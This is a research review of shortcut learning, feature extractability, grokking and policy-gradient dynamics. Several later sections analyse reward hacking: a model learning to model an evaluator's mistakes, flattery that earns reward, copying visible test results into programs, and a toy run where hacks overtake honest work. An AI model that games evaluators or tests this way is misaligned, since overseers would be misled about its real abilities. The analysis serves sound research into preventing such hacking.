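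The networks trained on 3,200 examples, with the core feature's predictivity held at 90%. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more available, the networks preferred it. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. One illustrative network had a bias of 0.53. Nesting had a similar effect, with networks favouring a shallowly embedded shortcut over a deeply embedded core feature.

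Linear models showed little of this bias toward the shortcut, but adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation produced it. A kernel calculation gives the same contrast for two-layer networks. The bias also grew with depth in an experiment where Hermann and colleagues changed only the size of the network. They amplified the shortcut 64 times as much as the core feature and gave it 85% predictivity.

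Amplifying a feature makes a linear model learn it sooner but doesn't change how much the model relies on it by the end of training, because the best linear solution doesn't depend on the amplification. In nonlinear networks, the amplified feature still had an advantage at the end of training. Language models are deep and nonlinear, so it would be unsafe to assume that a skill they learn slowly will eventually get its proper weight.

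To test the idea on images, Hermann and colleagues used the colour of a square as the core feature and the colour of a circle as the shortcut, and set the availability of each through the size of its shape. A ResNet-18, the image classifier used in several of the experiments on learning order, favoured the circle when it was larger. When the circle had four times the square's amplification, the network favoured it even though its colour was less predictive of the label.

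Hermann and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on photographs from Waterbirds, in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy rose on birds in their usual setting and fell sharply on birds in the wrong one. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. Since predictivity couldn't account for the difference, they conclude that the background must be more available than the bird.

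On its own, that argument wouldn't help a forecaster, because availability is just a name for whatever predictivity leaves unexplained. Their next experiment is more useful because they guessed in advance which properties made the background available. They then enlarged the birds, removed patches of background, or removed its colour, and each change made the networks rely more on the bird. Pretraining on ImageNet also increased reliance on the bird, though the pretrained networks still responded to the same changes.

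A forecaster also needs to measure the availability of features that nobody designed, but researchers disagree on how to define such a measure. *Sometimes less is more* lists proposals based on linear pieces, low frequency, small models and ease of decoding. It suggests that these measures would mostly agree on natural data, because they all reflect how much information it takes to describe the feature. Description length is an attempt to measure that information directly.

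### Measuring extractability in language models

In 2019, researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It labeled "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two contain the same words. Word overlap had indicated the correct answer in 90% of the training examples where it occurred. BERT used this shortcut even though a probe could recover the better feature, who did what to whom, from its internal representations with over 90% accuracy.

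Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two quantities explain such cases. The first is extractability, which they measured by description length. Suppose a sender has yes-or-no labels for whether a feature is present in each of 1,000 sentences, and the receiver already has the sentences. Without any model, sending the labels takes 1,000 bits. The sender can use fewer bits by sending a few labels, training a classifier on them, using its predictions to compress the next block of labels, and then retraining on everything sent so far. The total is very roughly 20 bits if the classifier masters the feature after about 20 sentences, and closer to 400 bits if it needs 400 sentences.

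Description length is therefore low when a classifier learns the feature accurately from few examples. This makes it close to the fairer test of learnability, in which one trains each behaviour separately from the same starting model. It is closer still because Lovering and colleagues let all of the language model's parameters change while training the classifier, where many probes keep the model fixed. They defined relative extractability as

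description length of the shortcut ÷ description length of the intended feature

A ratio above one means that the intended feature is easier to extract.

The second quantity is the evidence against the shortcut. Suppose the task is to recognise grammatical sentences, and every grammatical sentence in the training data begins with "often". An ungrammatical sentence that also begins with "often" is evidence that the word alone doesn't make a sentence grammatical. Lovering and colleagues measured this evidence as the share of training examples in which the shortcut appears without the intended feature, and varied it from 0% to 50%.

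They first tried artificial sequences of ten numbers, with a small network trained from scratch. The shortcut was always whether the number 2 appeared. When the intended feature was whether the number 1 appeared, the two were about equally easy, and 0.1% of examples were enough to eliminate errors. When it was whether the first and last numbers matched, its description length was about 398,000 bits, against 370 for the shortcut. The network then kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut. (The figure of 398,000 is about twice the cost of sending the labels with no model at all, because classifiers trained on the early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes.)

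They then paired intended and shortcut features in 20 grammar tasks and fine-tuned several language models on about 2,000 sentences for each. For every pair, they found the smallest amount of evidence a model needed to perform almost perfectly. The table gives the rank correlation between relative extractability and this amount. The correlation should be negative, since an intended feature that is easy to extract should need less evidence. The last column comes from Lovering and colleagues' later summary, which uses average test performance instead, so its correlations should be positive.

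| Model | Correlation with evidence needed | Correlation with average performance |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | 0.14 |

The correlations are fairly strong for the pretrained models. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models used it even if the training data contained no evidence against the shortcut. The LSTM's results are unclear, partly because this smaller network, which started with only pretrained word vectors, could solve just 11 of the 20 tasks even when no shortcut was available.

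Comparing the two features generally predicted the evidence needed better than measuring either one alone. For BERT, the intended feature's description length alone had a correlation of only 0.44 with it. For RoBERTa, though, the shortcut's description length alone predicted it almost as well as the ratio did, with a correlation of −0.73.

These results are the closest supervised test of the forecast, because the measurement is taken on the actual starting model before training. But 20 pairs built from three grammatical constructions is a small sample. Lovering and colleagues also only added evidence against the shortcut, whereas feedback training can add evidence for it, as when a hurried reader rejects a correct answer because it sounds unsure. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the same measure to training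 with rewards.

Lovering and colleagues also did not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature, as they acknowledge. *MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where it seems not to have been the cause. The study covered 25 document-search models, each of which turns a text into a list of numbers and returns the closest matches to a query. A person's gender was easy to extract from these numbers, and the models performed differently on queries about men and women. When the researchers removed gender information from the numbers, the difference remained, so its source was probably the queries or the documents. Gender extractability correlated strongly with performance on questions that required knowing someone's gender, but it was a poor predictor of performance on the benchmark as a whole. A high extractability score for a shortcut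 therefore matters only if using that feature helps the model do the task.

Training may also change how extractable the intended feature is. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some layers of an image classifier on data that contained a shortcut and the rest on clean data, then compared the errors. No single block of layers accounted for the shortcut. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding it, and the later ones mostly by losing features that were useful on clean data. A measurement taken before training can't capture that loss. Each part's contribution also varied a great deal between datasets and architectures.

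### Learning as compression

Lovering and colleagues found that extractability and evidence both matter, but they had no formula for trading one against the other. Marty and colleagues supply one. In their account, a network behaves as if it were choosing the rule p that minimises

L(p) + N × KL

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and KL is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost.

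The earlier example of this account had two rules, a shortcut and the intended rule. Adding a third changes the picture. Suppose the training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, and a very complex rule can also work out which environment each example came from and exploit its peculiarities. Take these invented costs:

- The shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.30 extra bits per example.
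- The robust rule, which uses only the intended feature, takes 1,000 bits and costs 0.05 per example.
- The environment rule takes 10,000 bits and makes no avoidable errors.

| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Environment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,050 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | **1,500** | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | **10,000** |

The robust rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.25 bits per example, so it becomes the better choice after 900 ÷ 0.25 = 3,600 examples. The environment rule takes another 9,000 bits and saves another 0.05 bits per example, so it becomes better than the robust rule after 9,000 ÷ 0.05 = 180,000 examples. The network should therefore learn the robust rule, which its designers want, only between those two points. With less data it should learn the shortcut, and with more it should learn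 the environment rule, which may fail in a new environment.

Marty and colleagues tested both switches with a version of Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below five or not. In the first test, the digit always indicated the right label, and its colour did so 75% of the time. Relying on colour therefore required about 0.81 extra bits per example, but colour is much easier to learn than the shapes of ten digits.

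The second test flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit did not predict them perfectly. Colour alone was useless because red indicated opposite labels in two equally common environments. One column of pixels carried a watermark that identified the environment. A network that memorised all 100 watermark patterns could combine the watermark with the colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones.

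To get the theory's predictions, they trained a separate network on each feature, with the other features shuffled so that they carried no information. They computed L(p) from how quickly each network learned, using Lovering and colleagues' block-by-block method. Then they trained fresh networks on the full data at many dataset sizes and recorded the size at which the networks shifted from relying on one feature to relying on the other.

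The predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976 across all configurations. As the theory required, the networks stopped relying on colour sooner when it was less reliable, and they took longer to start using the watermarks when there were more patterns to memorise. In the second test, reliance on the digit rose and then fell as the amount of data increased.

This is a more demanding test than a correlation over 20 grammar tasks, because the theory predicts a specific amount of data and the measurements behind it come from training on each feature separately. But the networks had only two hidden layers, the images were tiny, and each feature could be cleanly removed by shuffling. The theory also predicts a sudden switch, whereas the networks switched gradually and used both features for a while. Measuring a learning curve takes a lot of compute, because each point requires training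 a new network until it stops improving, so Marty and colleagues kept the task small.

The compression account also does not easily explain the networks that relied on one imperfect feature and ignored 49 perfect ones. If errors are penalized on every example, those networks should eventually have switched to the perfect features. Their datasets may have been too small for that, or gradient descent may have failed to find the better rule once the simple one had removed most of the error. The account describes the rule a network should end up with, but not how training gets there.

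### If the complex rule models the evaluator

The following extension of the theory goes well beyond Marty and colleagues' experiments, and nobody has tested it in feedback training. If the labels are an evaluator's verdicts, the robust rule corresponds to doing the task properly, and it mispredicts a verdict only when the evaluator is wrong. The complex rule does the task and also models the evaluator's mistakes, so it predicts every verdict.

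On this reading, the second switch would be the point at which a model goes from giving the right answer to giving whatever answer the evaluator will accept. More feedback would help at first, by moving the model off the crude shortcut, and would later do harm. With unlimited feedback, this agrees with the theorem about evaluators that make learnable mistakes, and the compression account would add an estimate of how much feedback it takes to reach that outcome.

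The estimate depends heavily on how often the evaluator errs. In the invented example, the robust rule's 0.05 bits per example correspond to a predictable mistake in about one verdict out of 180. If the evaluator errs in one verdict out of 20, this rises to about 0.29 bits. With the other numbers unchanged, the shortcut then needs the fewest total bits up to 33,000 examples, and the model of the evaluator needs the fewest after that, so there is no longer a period in which the network learns the intended skill.

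Pretraining could change the point at which either switch occurs. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already learned structure that makes complex rules shorter to describe. Those rules could include a model of a hurried reader as much as the intended skill.

Reinforcement learning also differs from the theory's setting in other ways. The policy determines which answers the evaluator sees, and it isn't trained to predict verdicts. If a weakness in the evaluator never appears in a rollout, it doesn't reduce the robust rule's reward, and training gives the model no signal to learn about it. The penalty for moving away from the starting model would also make it harder to learn a rule that requires very different answers.

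### When more data doesn't lead to the better feature

*Sometimes less is more*, published in October 2026, tests predictivity and availability on functions that are hard to learn. Each feature is a string of bits, half of which matter. Its value is the parity of those bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. As with the product of three inputs in the staircase example, finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't help a network predict the value.

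The length of the string sets how available the feature is. There are 70 ways to choose half the bits in an 8-bit string, 924 in a 12-bit string, and 12,870 in a 16-bit string. Adding noise lowers the feature's predictivity without changing the string's length. The study trained two networks from scratch, a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers.

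One experiment paired an 8-bit feature that had 85% predictivity with a second feature of 6 to 12 bits, whose predictivity ranged from chance to 100%. With at least 80,000 training examples, both networks always learned to use the more predictive feature. They chose a perfectly reliable 12-bit feature over the 8-bit one, although it had 13 times as many possible halves. This is evidence against a plain preference for simplicity and matches what the compression account predicts for a large dataset.

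Other experiments fit the account less well. In one, five short features each matched the label 60% of the time, while one longer feature always matched it. A majority vote of the five would be right only about 68% of the time, so using the longer feature could improve accuracy considerably. With 8,000 examples, both the MLP and the transformer fitted the training data almost perfectly, presumably by memorising many of the examples. But once the longer feature had 10 or more bits, they usually failed to use it. When every batch contained new examples, making memorisation impossible, the MLP improved throughout, but the transformer often got worse despite the more varied data.

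A simpler experiment helps to explain the transformer's failure. The task was a single noiseless 18-bit parity. After 10,000 updates on a training set of 8,000 examples, the transformer reached 76% accuracy on new examples. After 10,000 updates on a set of 80,000, it scored 50%, which is chance, and its accuracy on the training set itself was only 51%. With 100,000 updates on the larger set, it reached 100%. The additional data had slowed the optimisation, so 10,000 updates were too few for the transformer to learn anything from the larger set.

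The transformer handled noisy features better than the MLP did, but handled long features worse. The MLP tended to memorise noisy data but could learn longer features when it had enough examples. This comparison is limited because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, and the two used different learning rates and regularisation. Both were tiny by current standards, and neither was pretrained.

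The slowdown still matters for a forecast based on description length, because the compression account is based on the number of examples and assumes that the network trains until it converges, whereas a developer stops after a limited number of updates. Reinforcement learning may be more like training on new examples than making many passes over a fixed set, because it keeps producing new rollouts, though its prompts often repeat. If the same slowdown occurs in reinforcement learning, a model could have enough feedback to favour a difficult intended skill and still be using the shortcut when the run stops.

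## Does longer training replace a shortcut with the intended skill?

If a model is still using a shortcut when a run stops, an obvious response is to train it for longer. The best-known case where this works is grokking, in which a network's performance on unseen data rises, often suddenly, long after the network has fitted its training data. Whether longer training would also make a model drop a shortcut that fools the evaluator depends on what causes grokking.

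### A sudden jump with a gradual cause

Much of the research on grokking uses modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 50 gives 37, because the count returns to zero after 112. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network could get a perfect training score either by memorising about 3,800 answers or by learning modular addition.

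Accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100%. Accuracy on the other pairs stayed low and climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Anyone who stopped the run at 5,000 epochs would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations using standard trigonometric identities, and scores each possible answer c by

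cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets how far around the circle each step of one goes. The score is highest when c is the right answer, but some wrong answers come close. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of w, and only the right answer does well on all five. Removing any of these five frequencies made the network worse, while removing all the others made it slightly better.

Once the researchers knew the finished circuit (the mechanism inside the network that computes the answer), they could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. Until epoch 1,400, the network only memorised. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the adding circuit grew steadily and accounted for more of the network's output on the training pairs, although the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Performance on unseen pairs jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay, a penalty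 on large parameters that shrinks them slightly at every step, removed the memorised answers.

These measurements would have let a forecaster predict the change thousands of epochs ahead. But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished circuit to know what to measure, and they say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

### Why the memorised answers lose

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the replacement by the cost of each circuit. With weight decay, the network minimises

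classification loss + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

where the parameter norm measures the overall size of the parameters and α sets the strength of the penalty. The classification loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right answers, but greater confidence takes larger parameters. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with a smaller norm. Even when two circuits both fit the training data, gradient descent can still lower the total by strengthening the efficient one and weakening the other.

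A memorising circuit has to store something for every new training pair, so its norm grows with the dataset. The adding circuit already gives the right answer for a new pair, so its norm stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising D pairs takes a squared norm of 0.5 × D and adding takes 800. Weight decay of strength α penalises each circuit by α/2 times its squared norm, so the penalties are α × 0.25 × D and α × 400, which are equal at D = 1,600. Adding has the smaller penalty only when the dataset is larger than this critical size. Changing α doesn't move the critical size, because α multiplies both penalties, but it can change how long the replacement takes.

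How fast a circuit is learned matters separately from how efficient it is. In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues saw grokking only when the more efficient circuit was also slower to learn. When both circuits were learned at the same speed, the simulated network generalised straight away. When the slower circuit was also less efficient, it never grew, however long training went on.

To test the theory, they trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that nearly all of their output came from the adding circuit. The norm needed for a given confidence rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed constant in the adding ones, although it varied a lot between runs.

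In a second test, the researchers took networks that could already add and continued training them on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a certain size, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on unseen pairs fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The researchers had predicted this effect, which they call ungrokking, and believed nobody had reported it before. The size threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay, as the theory requires. Ungrokking means that a network can lose a general skill during further training even if every training example is correct.

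They also trained 200 networks on datasets slightly above their estimate of the critical size, where the two circuits should be about equally efficient. At least six networks settled at an intermediate accuracy, which is consistent with the theory but does not strictly follow from it.

### Grokking without weight decay

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, which this account can't explain as it stands. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network without weight decay on clock arithmetic, using a smaller clock with 23 numbers. The network still grokked, and its parameter norm rose.

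They propose that the network first trains in a "lazy" way, as in the kernel account of learning order, fitting the training data with the features that its random starting parameters provide. If those features suit the task badly, the fit doesn't carry over to new data. Later the network changes the features and finds a solution that works on new data.

They controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant lets the output change a lot while the parameters barely change, which keeps the network lazy for longer. With a small enough constant, the delay disappeared, even in the kind of transformer Nanda and colleagues studied. The delay also required a medium-sized dataset. With too little data the network never generalised, and with a lot of data the training and test losses fell together.

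Later experiments support parts of both accounts. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) repeatedly rescaled a transformer's parameters to keep their norm roughly constant. The network still generalised quickly and consistently, so the norm doesn't have to fall. They attribute grokking to the size of each update relative to the size of the parameters. Weight decay raises this ratio by shrinking the parameters. They could also trigger grokking by increasing the learning rate, even after several hundred thousand steps without it. But when they added layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a network's internal signals, the same treatment failed until they also applied weight decay to that component. Changing the features is therefore not enough if the changes don't lead to a better solution.

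Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the norm at different levels throughout training. Their networks grokked at whatever level they chose, but the time it took was proportional to

exp(7.5 × held norm ÷ usual norm at grokking)

so a norm 10% higher roughly doubled the wait. Changing the norm only once had little effect, because it soon returned to its usual course. Across the ranges they tested, the norm changed the time about 19-fold and the learning rate only about twofold, which fits poorly with the idea that relative update size is all that matters. Layer normalisation altered this effect too.

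*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two accounts. The network quickly reaches the lazy solution, then slowly drifts among solutions that all fit the training data. Weight decay starts or speeds up this drift. In either case, the network has to keep changing after it has fitted the data, and the change has to favour the general solution.

Researchers can also predict some cases of grokking. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising, and uses the measured time each takes to predict the model size at which grokking begins. For larger clocks, it predicts a narrower range of model sizes that grok consistently. On clocks with 193, 197 and 199 numbers, no tested size showed delayed generalisation in all ten runs. This method comes close to forecasting from relative learnability, but it applies to a task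 where researchers can train hundreds of tiny networks first.

### Delayed learning in language models

Whether language models show anything like this depends on how loosely one defines grokking. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe the standard version in realistic settings had so far failed. One difficulty is that a language model sees most of its pretraining text about once, so it has no fixed dataset to memorise before it generalises. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) therefore changes the definition. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for delayed generalisation in grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail.

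The evidence for sudden late improvement is clearer in reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes language models that made almost no progress on programming problems for a long time, then abruptly began to fully solve a larger share of the training problems. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Nemotron-14B. In one run, further training eventually made performance collapse. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that such plateaus can occur when training mixes shorter and longer problems, because the model earns almost no reward on the longer ones until practice on the shorter ones has made it accurate enough.

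But these models were not replacing a shortcut, because their training score is close to zero before the jump, whereas in modular addition it is already perfect. Until the jump, training is a search for any behaviour that earns reward, much as a network whose target is just a product of its inputs makes no visible progress until it succeeds. A run in which flattery already earns high reward would start with a shortcut in place.

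### Shortcuts that leave some errors

Experiments that plant a shortcut in the data are a closer comparison. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) added coloured borders to the CIFAR-10 photographs, with one colour for each of the ten classes. After 200 epochs of training, they tested the networks on photographs without borders.

| How often the border had the right colour in training | Accuracy without borders |
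|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

When the border was perfectly reliable, the network learned nothing useful about the photographs and did no better than the 10% expected from guessing, but it learned a good deal about them when the border was wrong 5% of the time.

Truong and Truong argue that weight decay moves networks from shortcuts to real features, but their results are mixed. Their small network had the best accuracy on images without borders at the weakest weight decay, while a larger ResNet-18 did best with a medium amount. On Waterbirds, where the background predicts the type of bird, accuracy on the group the network classified worst stayed between 7% and 10% at every strength they tried. So weight decay removes memorised sums but doesn't reliably remove a shortcut.

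A theoretical result helps explain why nearly perfect shortcuts persist. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer network learning whether two inputs differ, while a third input matches the label in most examples. The network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. It then classifies most examples correctly and with confidence, so they produce little further learning, and the shortcut suppresses learning of the real rule. If the exceptions are rare enough, the network ends up wrong on almost all of them, even with enough data to have learned the rule if there were no shortcut.

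LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that a network eventually learns the intended rule when exceptions to the shortcut make up a constant share of the data. The network still retains the shortcut, in a separate part from the rule. *Complexity Matters* (2024) also reports that networks retain the easier feature after learning the intended one well. A model that has stopped using a shortcut might therefore return to it quickly if the evaluator became less careful.

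Models can sometimes learn the intended skill even when the training data contains few exceptions to the shortcut. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to say whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. When the shortcut gave the right answer for 90% of the training examples, 23 of 30 two-layer networks with two attention heads learned the true rule. None did when the shortcut was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

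Their explanation is that the network soon fits the examples on which the shortcut works, so these stop affecting it much. The other 10% then produce 9 to 17 times as much of the learning signal. The evidence for this is correlational, and the staircase results suggest another possibility, that a partly reliable shortcut might supply the easy first step that a parity lacks.

Longer training helped only some of these networks. Among one-layer networks with one attention head, a third learned the true rule when the shortcut carried no information, and none did when the shortcut was 90% reliable. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer networks learned the true rule, but 15 of those 21 later lost it.

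### Where the analogy with fooling an evaluator fails

In modular addition, a network stops relying on memorised answers because memorising each new example takes a larger weight norm. Like the adding circuit, a flattering phrase works as well on new examples as on old ones, so adding prompts doesn't increase the norm it needs. If the phrase also takes a smaller norm than the intended skill, weight decay will favour it, whatever the size of the dataset.

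The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't change this. Suppose that model opens 1% of its answers with a certain phrase, and training makes it do so every time without changing anything else. The divergence is then ln(100), or about 4.6, for each prompt. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 units of reward per answer. Because it is averaged over prompts, it stays at 0.46 whether training uses a thousand prompts or a million. If the phrase raises the reward by more than that, the penalty won't remove it.

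A shortcut that looks like memorisation may also be no harder to learn when there are more coding problems. Memorising a separate answer for every problem would become harder as the number of problems grew. But a model that learns to copy the expected results from the visible tests into its program can use the same procedure on any problem with visible tests. The grid-colouring program with its three hard-coded answers could have come from either memorisation or copying.

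A shortcut that earns full reward produces no errors to push the model towards the intended skill. A memorising network also makes almost no training errors, but weight decay still moves it towards the general solution, because that solution needs smaller weights. If the shortcut needs weights no larger than the skill does, weight decay won't push the model towards the skill either. The compression account leads to the same conclusion.

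These results suggest when to expect late replacement, although they come from small networks and may not hold in feedback training.

| Shortcut | Does it lose reward on some prompts? | Does it cost more as prompts are added? | Late replacement by the intended skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers to the training prompts | No | Yes | Likely with many prompts and weight decay |
| A separate trick for each evaluator or test | No | Only if the new prompts bring new evaluators or tests | Possible if there are many of them |
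| A habit that the evaluator catches in a steady share of cases | Yes | No | Possible if the model can learn the skill before the run ends |
| A habit that always earns full reward | No | No | Not expected |

Developers can move a shortcut from the last row to the row above by improving the evaluator, but not by training longer with the same evaluator.

### The order of training

When the shortcut fails on some examples, the timing of those examples in training also matters. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs differed in three features, such as wing shape, which made eight kinds. One feature gave the right answer for six kinds and the wrong answer for the other two.

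Everyone saw each bug equally often over 240 trials, but in different orders. One group began with no exceptions and ended with exceptions in half the trials, another had the reverse, and a third had exceptions in a quarter of the trials in every block. Rubruck and colleagues also trained a small neural network on each person's sequence of trials. The table shows the strategy that best matched each learner's answers in a final test.

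| Order of training | People using only the simple rule | People using the rule and exceptions | Networks using only the simple rule | Networks using the rule and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 22.2% | 65.3% | 19.4% | 51.4% |
| Mixed throughout | 30.2% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 41.3% |
| Complex to simple | 56.9% | 19.4% | 58.3% | 29.2% |

The other people gave the same answer every time, answered at random or followed a wrong rule. Among those who saw a steady mixture, 30% of people who used the simple rule in one block mastered the exceptions in the next, compared with 12% of people who used some other strategy. For this group, the simple rule was often a step towards the full solution.

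Part of the effect came from what the learners had seen last. When Rubruck and colleagues gave every network the same mixed block at the end, the harm from the complex-to-simple order disappeared, and the benefit of the simple-to-complex order shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points of accuracy on the exceptions.

They explain the remaining benefit by what the network discards. Once the network has learned to ignore a feature, the feature barely activates it and produces only weak gradients, so it is hard to recover. Increasing the share of exceptions during training brings the feature back. This suggests that developers could add more cases that expose a shortcut as training goes on. But the simple rule here was part of the right answer, and the feedback was always correct. The result may not carry over to flattery, because flattery is not a step towards accuracy and an evaluator fooled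 by it won't mark the model wrong on the exceptions.

Earlier practice also affected how much the simple-to-complex order helped. In a second experiment, 1,027 people first practised on different bugs, using a rule based on either one feature or a combination of two. The simple-to-complex order raised the share who mastered the exceptions from 41.7% to 78.8% after one-feature practice and from 51.4% to 73.4% after two-feature practice. Networks showed a similar difference, which disappeared when Rubruck and colleagues kept the hidden layer fixed. How easily a network gives up a simple rule therefore depends partly on the features it learned in earlier training.

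## How does reinforcement learning choose between two behaviours that both earn reward?

The networks that sorted bugs received the right answer after every trial, so they could learn from exceptions they had never sorted correctly. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model tried, so it can't reinforce a correct solution or a loophole until that behaviour appears in a rollout. When both appear and earn reward, the outcome depends on how quickly each becomes more common.

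### How fast each behaviour grows

Suppose a model can respond to a task in only a few ways, and it gives each response a number η, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

πₐ = exp(ηₐ) / (sum of exp(η) over all responses)

The average reward r̄ is the sum of each response's probability times its reward. Raising ηₐ slightly raises πₐ at the rate πₐ(1 − πₐ) and lowers every other probability π_b at the rate πₐπ_b. Adding up these effects on the average reward gives πₐrₐ − πₐr̄, so gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to

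πₐ (rₐ − r̄)

The term in brackets is the advantage, the response's reward minus the current average reward. Because of the factor πₐ, common responses get larger updates than rare ones with the same advantage.

Two behaviours that earn the same reward therefore don't grow at the same rate. Suppose a model fails 90% of the time and earns a reward of 1 through one behaviour 6% of the time and through another 4% of the time. The average reward is 0.1, so the two updates are 0.054 and 0.036. The more common behaviour grows faster, which makes its next update larger. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, the model uses the first behaviour about 92% of the time and the second about 7%.

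With any number of behaviours, those that earn less than the maximum reward eventually disappear. Among those that earn the maximum, the ratio of a more common behaviour to a rarer one keeps rising. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves both results.

The formula for the optimum with a KL penalty instead left the odds between two equally rewarded responses unchanged. It describes where training with the penalty would end, while this formula describes the path that training takes without it.

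### Honest work first, hacking later

Geodesic Research, a group that studies how to prepare models for reinforcement learning, considers a case in which a model can solve 80% of tasks honestly, while a hack always works. A hack earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average.

Suppose the model starts with 90% failures, 9% honest attempts and 1% hacks. The average reward is 0.082, and the updates are:

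- honest: 0.09 × (0.8 − 0.082) ≈ 0.065
- hacking: 0.01 × (1 − 0.082) ≈ 0.009

The logit for honest behaviour grows about seven times as fast as the logit for hacking, even though hacking earns more reward. While most attempts fail, the average reward is low and almost any rewarded behaviour beats it, so the size of the update depends mainly on how common the behaviour is.

Once failures are gone, the difference in reward between honest attempts and hacks determines the updates. With 99% honest attempts and 1% hacks, the average reward is 0.802. Honest attempts now earn slightly less than average, so their update is about −0.002, while the update for hacking is about +0.002. The table shows the results of the exact equation, starting from the original shares and using a learning rate of 0.1.

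| Step | Failures | Honest attempts | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 39% | 59% | 2% |
| 500 | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| 17,000 | 0.1% | 97.0% | 2.9% |
| 19,000 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 96.9% |

Hacking takes about 15,000 steps to return to its starting share of 1%, then fewer than 4,000 more to reach 97%. For most of the run, someone evaluating the behaviour would have reason to think that training had settled on honest work.

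The length of the honest period depends on the update rule as well as on the rewards. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities, removes the factor πₐ. The ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded behaviours then stays fixed. In the example, hacking would gain on honest attempts from the first step and overtake them after about 110 steps, compared with about 18,000 under the ordinary gradient. Practical training follows neither rule exactly, because optimisers rescale the updates and each parameter of a language model affects many behaviours at once. The equation is therefore better evidence that an early lead can matter than of how long that lead will last.

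The equation also leaves out most of what learnability meant in the earlier sections. Each behaviour in it is a single option that is either chosen or not, so the behaviour's growth depends only on its share and its reward. A language model may need to build a skill from many parts before that skill earns any reward, and the equation has no term for how hard that is.

### What a batch of rollouts contains

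The exact equation averages over every possible rollout, so even the rarest behaviour gets a small update. A real run samples a finite number of rollouts, and a batch of 64 will usually miss a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand rollouts.

Over a whole run, such a behaviour will probably appear anyway. With 32 prompts per update and eight rollouts for each, it turns up about once every four updates. It's harder to find in testing. Someone who checks 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of missing it, and would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

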